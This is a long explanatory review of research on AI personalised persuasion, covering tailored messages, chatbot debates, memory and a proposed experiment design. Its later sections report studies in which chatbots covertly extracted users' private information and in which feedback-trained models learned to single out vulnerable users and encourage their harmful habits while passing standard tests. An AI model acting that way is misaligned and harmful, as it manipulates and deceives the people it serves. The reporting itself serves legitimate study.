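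The AI's mismatched posts did worse on ratings than on donations. In the second experiment, people rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its tailored posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. Neither tailoring nor mismatching significantly changed the ratings of human-written posts. The AI may have relied more on cues about the intended audience, which would make mismatches more obvious, but the experiments didn't test this.

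### Two comparisons that answer different questions

In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still described research on personalised persuasion as divided, with some studies finding gains over generic messages and other large ones finding little. Part of the confusion comes from treating two comparisons as if they were one. If *T*, *M* and *G* are the effects of the tailored, mismatched and generic messages, then

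$$T - M = (T - G) + (G - M)$$

The advantage of tailored over mismatched messages is the gain from correct tailoring plus the loss from incorrect tailoring, each measured against a generic message. This advantage can be large even when correctly tailored messages persuade no better than generic ones, or persuade less.

| Result | Tailored minus mismatched | Tailored minus generic | Generic minus mismatched |
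|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, percentage points (Hackenburg and Margetts) | 4.66 | −2.75 | 7.41 |
| Ratings of AI posts, out of 7 (Caffier and colleagues, second experiment) | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Donations, % of bonus (Caffier and colleagues, second experiment) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Digital privacy, percentage points (Hackenburg and Margetts) | −0.01 | 1.65 | −1.66 |

On NATO, a campaign would have done better to send everyone the generic message than to tailor it. Without generic messages, the experiment would have looked like a clear success for microtargeting, because the tailored message beat the mismatched one by almost 5 points. In the ratings of AI posts, the whole advantage of tailored over mismatched posts came from the mismatched posts doing worse than generic ones. Donations were the only outcome where nearly all of the advantage came from tailored posts doing better than generic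 ones.

The first column also depends on how poorly the mismatched message fits the reader. Suppose Ruth, the nurse from the earlier example, receives a letter written for a shop owner worried about customer parking. Her own letter about asthma would be much more persuasive, and the gap would grow if the other letter were even less relevant to her. Neither result would show that the asthma letter is more persuasive than the leaflet, which already argues for cleaner air.

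A regulator considering limits on personal data needs to know how personalised messages compare with a generic one, because a campaign without the data would send the generic one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments can't separate the appeal of matched messages from the weakness of mismatched ones.

Mismatched messages are still useful as a control. The instruction to tailor may itself change a text, for instance by making it longer or more vivid. Tailored and mismatched messages share that instruction, so comparing them shows whether correct data matter. On digital privacy, both the tailored and the mismatched message scored higher than the generic one. The difference from the generic message was not statistically significant. If it was real, it came from the instruction to tailor and not from knowing the reader.

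The loss from mismatching also matters in practice, because personal data contain errors. If a share *p* of a campaign's profiles are right and the rest are completely wrong, tailored messages have an average effect of *pT* + (1 − *p*)*M*. When tailored messages beat mismatched ones, this is better than sending everyone the generic message only if

$$p > \frac{G - M}{T - M}$$

Suppose a generic letter moves people by 5 points, a correctly tailored one by 6 and a mismatched one by 2. Tailoring then beats the generic letter on average only if more than three-quarters of the campaign's profiles are right. Caffier and colleagues similarly recommend generic content when the data may be unreliable.

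### When the topic matters more than the reader

A campaign that doesn't tailor its messages to individuals can send everyone a generic text or one written in a style that suits the subject. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, studied the second option in three experiments with 618 people in China, most of them young graduates. Participants compared two GPT-4 messages, one written for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it.

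In the first experiment, matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. The researchers noticed that tailoring had changed the arguments as well as the style. A smartwatch advert for people low in openness described health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included little about what it did.

For the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same main functions in both adverts. This time, in nearly every comparison, people high in a trait favoured the message written for that trait more than people low in it did. This suggests, in answer to Teeny and Matz's question, that tailoring may work when it keeps the strongest arguments and changes only their presentation. It might also explain why Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages did so badly on China, if GPT-4 replaced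 good general arguments with weaker ones aimed at the reader. But Xu and colleagues tested the two kinds of prompt on separate groups without randomly assigning people to them, so the evidence for their solution is only suggestive.

The third experiment covered five more topics. Matching effects appeared in 16 of 18 comparisons, but people also shared preferences regardless of their own personalities. They liked energetic, sociable wording for a music festival and warm, caring wording for disaster relief. Xu and colleagues call these shared expectations "topic stereotypes" and found that they often had larger effects than personality matching. For bottled water, which has no strong stereotype, people had no clear overall preference.

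A matching effect can appear even when tailoring would backfire. Suppose people compare two festival adverts on a scale from 1 (favours the quiet advert) to 11 (favours the lively one), with 6 as the midpoint. If extraverts average 9 and introverts average 7, personality affects preference, but both groups still prefer the lively advert on average. Sending introverts the quiet one would therefore be a mistake.

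Xu and colleagues suggest starting with the style that fits the topic when expectations are strong, and using personality tailoring mainly for neutral topics. Their experiments didn't include a message written without any personality in mind, so they can't show whether even the successful tailoring would have beaten an ordinary advert.

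## What personal data adds to a conversation

Giving a chatbot facts about a person before a conversation seems to make it slightly more persuasive, at least with the kinds of facts researchers have tried. The most precise estimate is a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. A much better-known figure, an 81% rise in the odds of agreement, comes from comparing an AI that had personal data with humans who had none, so it doesn't measure what the data added.

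### The 81% figure

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes 600 short online debates involving 900 Americans. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then debated either another participant or GPT-4 on one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant was randomly assigned a side, regardless of their own views. In half of the debates, one side could see the other's six survey answers. When GPT-4 had these answers, it was instructed to use them "astutely" to choose persuasive arguments.

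Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. No group skipped the debate, so the researchers used debates between two humans without personal data as their baseline. They estimated how much each of the other versions changed the odds that people finished closer to their opponent's side.

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | How often the first was more persuasive, leaving out ties |
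|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against humans without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 without data, against humans without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| Humans with data, against humans without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 60% |

The last column converts the odds ratios to shares, which are more intuitive; 50% would mean no difference. An odds ratio of *r* corresponds to a share of *r*/(1 + *r*), so 1.812 becomes 64%.

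The first row combines the effects of two changes. Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplied the odds by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 the personal data multiplied them by a further 1.487, for a combined factor of 1.81. Only the last row shows the effect of adding the data to GPT-4. Its interval runs from a small decrease in the odds to more than a doubling, and its P value of 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

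The original paper, published in May 2025, gave a P value of 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed the 0.04 to a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion. By then the headline figure had circulated for more than two years, since *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version with 820 participants, reported a rise of 81.7%. Work from before September 2026 may therefore cite the experiment for the withdrawn conclusion.

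The corrected paper still claims that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The information did seem to help GPT-4 and hinder humans, but neither change was statistically significant. The humans also got no extra time to read their opponent's details and work out how to use them.

### Three ways of using the data

Hackenburg and colleagues had about 91,000 conversations to analyse, from the British experiments described earlier. They tried three methods of personalisation:

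- **Data in the prompt.** The model's instructions included the person's initial score on the issue and their written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models further on example conversations, about half of which came with personal data. This included the score, the explanation and the nine further items mentioned earlier, such as age, education and party.
- **A reward model.** This is a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In a random half of conversations, the reward model could also use the personal data.

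Using personal data added an average of 0.43 points across all three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without it, conversations moved people by 8.5 points. A rule against using such data would have removed about a twentieth of the chatbots' persuasive effect in these experiments.

The pooled figure combines 11 estimates, ranging from −0.20 to 0.94 points, for different methods and groups of models. Four are statistically significant. Several of the estimates' intervals extend above 1 point, so a particular method could have a larger effect than the average suggests.

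No method consistently produced the largest gain from personal data. Among open-source models, personal data added 0.02 points with fine-tuning alone, 0.89 with the reward model alone and 0.94 with both. But in the third experiment, which used only commercial models, it added more without the reward model (0.77 points) than with it (0.35).

Hackenburg and colleagues see the result as support for the idea that people respond to messages in broadly similar ways. Another possible explanation is that people do respond differently, but the models were poor at exploiting the differences. The reward model, for instance, had only 12 to 20 replies to choose from, and might have done better with more.

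### Do the two results conflict?

The two experiments appear to conflict much less when both are used to compare an AI that has personal data with the same AI without it. Personal data raised the odds by 48.7% in one experiment and produced a 0.43-point gain in the other. These results are hard to compare because they use different units.

A rough conversion is possible using standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A common approximation is

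$$\text{difference in standard deviations} \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \times \ln(\text{odds ratio})$$

The standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 16 points, after allowing for people's initial opinions. Their estimate of 0.43 points is then about 0.03 standard deviations, or a rise in odds of about 5%, with an interval from 3% to 8%. That interval lies entirely inside the one from the debates, which runs from −3% to 128%.

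Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, far too few to distinguish a 5% rise in odds from a 50% rise, so the debate results are compatible with the much smaller effect in the British experiments. The British experiments were far larger and should count for more, but only for conversations like the ones they tested. The debates were unusual in ways that might have made personal data more useful.

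One difference is that GPT-4's instructions in the debates limited it to one or two sentences in each of three stages. With so little space, choosing the argument that suits the particular person may matter a lot, whereas a chatbot that makes 10 or 20 claims may include that argument anyway. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that personal data made no visible difference to GPT-4's writing style and suggests that the data might have changed which issues the model raised.

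Another difference is that participants argued for an assigned side, so their messages revealed less about their own opinions. Without their survey answers, GPT-4 had little other information about them. Arguing for a side may also have helped to convince them of it. In every version except the one where GPT-4 had the survey answers, participants tended to move towards the position they had just defended.

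Differences in the personal data are a less likely explanation. The debates used six demographic facts, while the richer methods in the British experiments used most of the same kinds of fact plus people's opinions and their reasons for them. If more information made a chatbot much more persuasive, the British experiments should have shown the larger gain.

### A chatbot without supplied data still adapts

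A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what people tell it, as when Ruth mentioned her night shifts. The 0.43 points from the British experiments therefore measure only what supplying personal data in advance adds. They don't measure how persuasive the chatbot would have been if it had ignored what people wrote.

Some well-known experiments can't measure even the advantage of starting with personal data, because they didn't include a chatbot without it for comparison. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy beliefs with them. This reduced those beliefs by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. But as Yazan and colleagues point out, GPT-4 personalised all the persuasive conversations. The result therefore shows that personalised conversations can work, without establishing whether the personalisation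 was the reason.

Yazan and colleagues also describe a study of voters by Lin and colleagues. In three experiments, a chatbot tailored its answers to each participant's political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as its most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment added a group that received non-personalised answers, and found no significant difference between the two approaches.

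Neither the debates nor the British experiments can show whether personal data matters more in conversation than in a fixed message. The debates had no fixed messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of personal data only among people who had conversations. It would be misleading to compare the 0.43-point gain they found with the 1.4-point loss that Hackenburg and Margetts found for tailored messages, because the two studies used different models, countries, issues and data.

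### Personal references and a warm tone

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, rather than whether it can work. Personal data gives a persuader more options without removing any, because the persuader can ignore it. In principle, the data can't make a chatbot less persuasive, although the chatbot may use it badly in practice.

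Yazan and colleagues found an example in an experiment with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It made the same arguments to everyone, but the researchers varied two features of how it presented them:

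- **Personal context.** The chatbot mentioned the person's field of work or study, or their hobbies, and explained its points with analogies and terms from that field.
- **Warmth.** It opened with a friendly greeting, praised the question and added emojis.

The table shows how far people's confidence in the experts fell on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No personal context | Personal context |
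|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The neutral chatbot without personal context had the largest effect. Adding personal context to it reduced the effect by 7.6 points after adjustment for differences between the groups (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.2). Adding personal context to the warm chatbot raised the effect by 4.1 points, but the interval ran from −2.5 to 10.7, so the true change could be zero or a small reduction. An evaluator who tested only the neutral version would conclude that personal data weakens persuasion and would miss that it had no clear effect in the warm version.

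The personal references added about 21 words per answer without adding anything about the flood barrier, which may have diluted the arguments. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the warm chatbot's answers grew by the same amount without becoming less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background may suit a friendly chatbot but seem out of place in a neutral one, and that people may have recognised the tailoring as an attempt to persuade them. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

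The changes in confidence didn't carry over into decisions. In all four versions of the chat, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it afterwards, with no detectable difference between versions.

This is a narrow test of personal data. The chatbot announced that it was using the person's background, which someone really trying to persuade might avoid. It also couldn't choose different arguments for different people, although that may be how personal data helped in the debates, if it helped at all. With only about 100 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise. The experiment still shows that a clumsy use of personal data can make a chatbot less persuasive, so an evaluator who finds no gain from one set of instructions shouldn't assume that others would fail.

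### Genetically modified food

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether some combinations of personal data work better than others in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*. They had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. The chatbot received no personal data, demographic data, the person's views on the food's risks, or both kinds of data.

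Attitudes became more favourable in all four groups, rising on average from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. There was no comparison group without a conversation, so some of that rise may have other causes, such as people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The table shows how much further attitudes moved when the chatbot had personal data.

| Data given to the chatbot | Extra change on the seven-point scale | P value |
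|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.060 | 0.494 |
| Views on risk | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.193 | 0.031 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that personalisation works only when it combines demographics with beliefs about the issue, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared three groups with the control, which made a significant result more likely to arise by chance, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a P value below 0.017. The difference between 0.193 and 0.107 is also small relative to the margin of error, so the combination may be no better than views on risk alone.

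On a 100-point scale, the gain from both kinds of data would be about 3.2 points, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 6.2, which again includes the 0.43 points from the British experiments. The gain was clearest among people who already took a more favourable view of the risks. It was smaller and not statistically significant among those who were more worried. If this pattern is real, the data helped least with the people a campaign for such food would most need to persuade.

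The control group in this study shows how difficult it is to create a conversation without personalisation. Before the chat, every participant chose their main concerns about the economic, ecological, health or moral effects of genetically modified food, and the chatbot's first answer addressed them. Even the chatbot without personal data therefore began with what worried the person most, which left less for the supplied data to add.

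### Personal data that the experiments left out

The personal data in the four experiments covered demographics, political views, opinions on an issue and the reasons for them, fields of work or study, and hobbies. People would give nearly all of this to a stranger running a survey. None of the experiments gave the chatbot a person's income or debts, medical history, private messages or relationship problems. The Chinese study came closest to using people's fears by asking about the risks of genetically modified food, but that is very different from knowing that someone has panic attacks or is afraid of losing their job.

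None of these studies gave the chatbot months of earlier conversations. A long chat history might reveal which arguments someone has accepted before, when they tend to be tired or upset, and whose opinion they trust. Over many conversations, people may also tell a chatbot things they would never put in a survey, which they fill in once and know a researcher will read.

More intimate data may not make much difference. Richer data didn't produce large gains in the British experiments, and if people mostly respond to the same arguments, knowing them better won't help much. But those experiments used arguments about public policy, where the case for a proposal is largely the same for everyone. The case for taking out a loan, leaving a partner or stopping a medicine depends much more on the individual. For example, knowing that Ruth is two months behind on her rent could be very useful to a chatbot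 selling her credit, even though it may be of little use to one arguing about air quality.

People also now discuss these decisions with chatbots that may have access to the relevant data, for example through ChatGPT's bank-account connections. The existing experiments are good evidence that a voter's age, party and stated opinions add little to a political conversation, but they provide almost no evidence about what a bank statement adds to a conversation about money.

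## What a chatbot learns and remembers about its user

A chatbot can learn a lot about its users from what they type, even without a profile of them. In trials lasting up to a month, letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations had only small effects on how people saw it and what they told it. Those trials have no reported results on whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive.

### How a chat without a profile becomes personal

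Suppose Ruth opens the campaign's chatbot again, and it has no information about her. This time she doesn't mention her shifts. The conversation can still become personal in four steps:

1. Disclosure. Ruth writes that she might vote yes if she trusted the council, but it promised free parking at the hospital and now staff pay £60 a month.
2. Inference. She hasn't said where she works, but her complaint suggests the hospital. It also suggests that her main objection is about trust, so more arguments about clean air probably won't help.
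3. Changed reply. The chatbot stops talking about air quality. It tells her that the council can spend the money only on transport, and that the plan includes a night bus to the hospital.
4. Further disclosure. Ruth answers that a night bus would be a relief, because her car needs repairs she can't afford.

The chatbot can now repeat the steps, starting from a more private fact. It never asked about money, and Ruth might have skipped a survey question about it. The chatbot can use what she said without any special feature, because a language model normally bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If it guesses wrongly about the hospital, she can correct it in her next message, whereas a letter based on a wrong guess stays wrong.

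When researchers call a chatbot "not personalised", they usually mean that they gave it no data about the user in advance, or that they erased its memory of the user between sessions. It can still adapt within a conversation, and preventing that takes a special control condition, which the next section describes.

### How much people reveal

Some chatbots may try to learn private facts about their users. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied 84 people who used chatbots for ordinary tasks, unaware that the chatbots had been instructed to obtain private information from them. The most effective version, which adapted its approach to each person, obtained the specific kind of information it was told to obtain 73.3% of the time on average. Chatbots with the same instructions but no particular strategy still obtained some private information in 54.8% of cases. The results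 were similar for the three language models tested, one of which was quite small.

Participants didn't notice the strategies. They rated the chatbots that used them as more empathetic and trustworthy, and often assumed that the questions were necessary for good advice. Withholding a profile from a chatbot therefore gives users little protection if its operator wants the information, and users' own judgments are a poor test of whether it behaved well. The experiment was small, and it measured what people disclosed but not whether the chatbots could use that information to persuade them.

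People also reveal a lot without any hidden instructions. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined records that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI and donated to research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. Only 4% of these memories followed an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without such a request, although the researchers' search for these phrases may have missed some.

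About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information, most often what the person wanted or hoped for. One recorded that a user feared failure in big career decisions, another that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and a third that a user relied on ChatGPT partly because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The persuasion experiments left out this kind of intimate data.

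ChatGPT mostly didn't have to infer what it saved about users. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with what the user had written. It classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as following logically from them, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess. Some memories may have looked unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Even a memory that matches the conversation may be wrong, because people don't always describe themselves accurately.

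Saved memories probably understate what a chatbot could learn. GPT-4o classified more than half of the 22,971 messages in these conversations as containing personal details, but only 2,050 led to a saved memory. The conversations may have been more personal than most, because the researchers chose ones in which ChatGPT had saved a memory.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A system can also pick up information that the user never types. In the November 2026 experiment *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size after every turn, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

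Before participants knew whether the chatbot had the measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it did and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, access to the measurements was also associated with an extra shift in participants' opinions of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

On a 100-point scale, that would be about 9.5 points, more than twenty times the average gain from supplied data in the British experiments. The true effect may be far smaller, since the estimate comes from only 24 people and its interval runs from 1 to 18 points.

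It's also unclear whether the measurements themselves made the difference, because the chatbot without them also lacked the instructions to infer a state and choose a tone. Those instructions may have changed its style whatever the person's heart rate. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, so it may have persuaded people by asserting more and asking less. In an earlier check with other material, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both the measurements and the instructions, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. That shows that the combination changed the replies, but not that the model inferred anyone's emotions correctly. A better control would give the chatbot another person's heart rate, much as tests of tailored text use mismatched messages.

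After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in their ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The sensing's effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. Participants always learned about the sensing at the midpoint, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing said afterwards, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

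### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues gave the chatbot a memory of previous days, the user's answers to an intake survey, or neither. They analysed data from 992 people who each completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes. The chatbots gave relationship advice and were told to help people think through topics such as boundaries and forgiveness. The trial did not measure attempts to persuade, because the chatbots had no position to argue for.

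Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate, at about the same rate whether or not it remembered them. The researchers attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly vary the number of conversations, and the topic changed every day, which could have affected the conversations' intimacy.

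People also told the chatbot without memory a great deal about themselves. Someone who spends 20 minutes describing a row with their sister has given it most of what it needs to advise them about the row, so an intake survey or a summary from the day before may not add much.

The groups did differ in how they shared information and responded to advice:

- The number of personal details in people's messages rose about 60% faster from day to day with the chatbot that had memory than with the one that had no personal data. People didn't report sharing more, which suggests that they may not have noticed.
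- In a task at the end, people in the memory group accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions for using a household object than the group without personal data did. They didn't accept more of its impossible ones.
- After five days, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot had no personal data.
- On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The survey group then caught up over the following days.

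Memory can't have caused the first-day result, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Both personalised chatbots had long instructions on how to tailor their replies, and the researchers suggest that these instructions may explain the difference.

Only the difference in comfort with experts was both preregistered and still significant after correction for multiple tests. The other differences came from exploratory analyses and need to be replicated. If the increase in disclosure is real, it is probably the most important of these results for persuasion, because people would tell a chatbot with memory more, giving it more to remember. The trial tested only part of this process, since its chatbots were instructed to use what people had said and not to speculate beyond it.

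### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 2,028 UK adults. For four weeks, participants talked with a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this behaviour by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which made it harder for users to override than if they had used a written instruction.

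The table shows differences in average ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Memory, compared with no memory | Relationship-seeking, compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| Seems conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 |
| Engaging | no detectable difference | +7.4 |

People noticed when the chatbot had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 when it had memory and 33.0 when it didn't. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health.

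Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding one. A friendly manner can apparently make a chatbot seem to know someone when it doesn't. Evaluators who ask participants whether a chatbot felt personal may therefore be measuring its tone. If a product with memory turns out to be more persuasive than one without, evaluators should check whether it is also friendlier before attributing the difference to memory.

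The relationship-seeking chatbot made people slightly more willing to share personal information (by 2.5 points) and to rely on the chatbot (by 2.7 points). Both effects could help a persuader. But the same adjustment also made the model much more sycophantic, or likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these settings covered a slightly wider range than the trial used. Such a chatbot might mostly confirm what its users already think, which an experiment that measures only changes of opinion would not detect.

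Some effects depended on how long people had been using the chatbot. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A test of a single conversation would have overstated these versions' appeal and missed the growing attachment. Persuasiveness might also change with familiarity, which a single conversation can't show.

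### Treating susceptible users differently

A company could also unintentionally create a chatbot that treats some users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits.

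Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions included hints that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to single them out when the descriptions contained no such hints. It did this because it earned the most approval, although no one had instructed it to look for vulnerable people.

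This model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it led to subtler manipulation in another setting, where the chatbot booked tickets.

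The experiment is two years old, used much weaker models than today's, and involved no real users. It also rewarded winning approval, which isn't the same as changing opinions. But it shows a weakness in judging personalisation by its average effect. If personal data made a chatbot 20 points more persuasive for 2% of people and no more persuasive for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about the size of the gain in the British experiments. There is no particular reason to think this happened there, but the average alone can't rule it out.

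### Persuasion over months

The chatbots in the trials by Akbulut and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues had little to remember. By the last day of Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, the chatbot with memory had summaries of 60 to 80 minutes of conversation. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot had about two to three hours of conversation after a month of short chats. Someone who uses an assistant for work, health questions and family problems could exceed that amount within a week or two.

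Kirk and colleagues did collect data on persuasion. Each week, their participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Because the chatbot's memory varied at random, these data could show whether memory made it more persuasive, but the researchers left the results on influence for a separate paper.

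Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot that slipped brief political arguments into everyday conversations. Participants in every group could import their preferences and history from the AI system they normally used, so the experiment can't show whether this information made the arguments more or less effective.

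This leaves several questions about persuasion over months untested:

- whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as it learns which arguments have worked on a particular person
- whether people who have grown attached to a chatbot resist its arguments less
- whether something a person says in one setting, such as a late-night conversation about debt, makes them easier to persuade in another
- whether any such effect is concentrated in a small number of people.

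Some developers already design for the first of these. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system for selling insurance that records how persuadable each customer persona is and which strategies have worked on that persona.

Long memory may add little. Ruth's first message contained most of what matters for an argument about a road charge, and a chatbot that had talked with her for a year might have nothing better to say. It might also put her off by bringing up something she had forgotten telling it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same assistant for several months, erasing the assistant's memory every night for one group, and then having both versions argue for the same proposal.

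## An experiment that separates conversation from personalisation

To find out whether personal data matters more in a conversation than in a fixed message, researchers need at least four groups: people who get a fixed message with personal data, a fixed message without it, a chat with it, or a chat without it. The experiments closest to this design each lack one of these groups. The design is simple but expensive, because the effects are probably small and detecting them takes many participants. If personal data increased the persuasive effect of a chat by one point more than that of a fixed message, researchers would need about 50,000 people to detect the difference reliably.

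### Six groups and a control

The first four groups each get one item from the road-charge campaign, either the leaflet, the letter or one of the two chats. A fifth group gets a letter based on somebody else's data, and a sixth gets a chat based on somebody else's data. Ruth, for instance, might get a letter about customer parking that would suit a shop owner.

| | No personal data | The person's own data | Another person's data |
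|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed message** | F0 | FP | FM |
| **Conversation** | C0 | CP | CM |

A seventh group has a neutral chat about an unrelated topic. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. This control measures how opinions change when people spend a few minutes with a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade them.

The experiment then has five steps:

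1. Everyone answers the same questions about themselves, even people who will get a generic version. Otherwise the questions could cause a difference between the groups.
2. Everyone rates the road charge from 0 to 100.
3. Software assigns each person to a group at random.
4. The person reads or chats.
5. The person rates the road charge again.

Each person should be in only one group, because someone who has already changed their mind after reading a letter can't respond afresh to a chat. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that this design is also the most common.

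The simplest way to create the mismatched groups is to shuffle the profiles, giving each person a randomly chosen participant's profile. Caffier and colleagues instead used near-opposites. Middle-aged people had no opposite age group, so they were randomly assigned an "old" or "young" profile. Using opposites exaggerates the errors that a campaign's records would normally contain.

A mismatched profile is harder to maintain in a chat than in a letter. If the chatbot mentions a shop that Ruth doesn't own, she can say so, and the chatbot may then drop the false profile and start adapting to her. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling the chatbot to use the profile without mentioning it, and they should count how often people correct the chatbot.

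### What each comparison measures

Suppose the experiment produces these average ratings, all invented, and the neutral-chat group finishes at 48:

| | No personal data | The person's own data | Another person's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed message** | 52 | 53 | 50 |
| **Conversation** | 54 | 57 | 53 |

Subtracting 48 gives each version's persuasive effect. The leaflet moved people by 4 points, for example, and the chat without a profile by 6. We can then answer three questions about personal data by making three comparisons.

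**How much does supplied data add to a conversation?**

$$CP - C0 = 9 - 6 = 3$$

**How much does it matter that the data describe the right person?**

$$CP - CM = 9 - 5 = 4$$

This is larger than the first result because another person's data made the chat one point less persuasive than having no data.

**Does supplied data add more to a conversation than to a fixed message?**

$$(CP - C0) - (FP - F0) = (9 - 6) - (5 - 4) = 2$$

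Personal data made the chat 3 points more persuasive but the letter only 1 point more persuasive. This 2-point difference is the interaction effect. A test of letters alone would have missed two-thirds of the gain from using personal data in a chat.

A researcher who compared only the leaflet with the profiled chat would find a 5-point difference but could not separate its sources. Here, conversation alone adds 2 points, personal data in a letter adds 1, and combining conversation with personal data adds a further 2.

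An interaction effect doesn't always mean that evaluators need to test the combination. In the invented results, conversation multiplied the leaflet's effect by 1.5 and personal data multiplied it by 1.25. If both multipliers applied to the profiled chat, its effect would be 4 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 7.5 points. That includes an interaction effect of half a point, which an evaluator could have predicted from the other three groups. The profiled chat's effect was 9 points, 1.5 more than predicted, and only a test of the profiled chat could have shown this.

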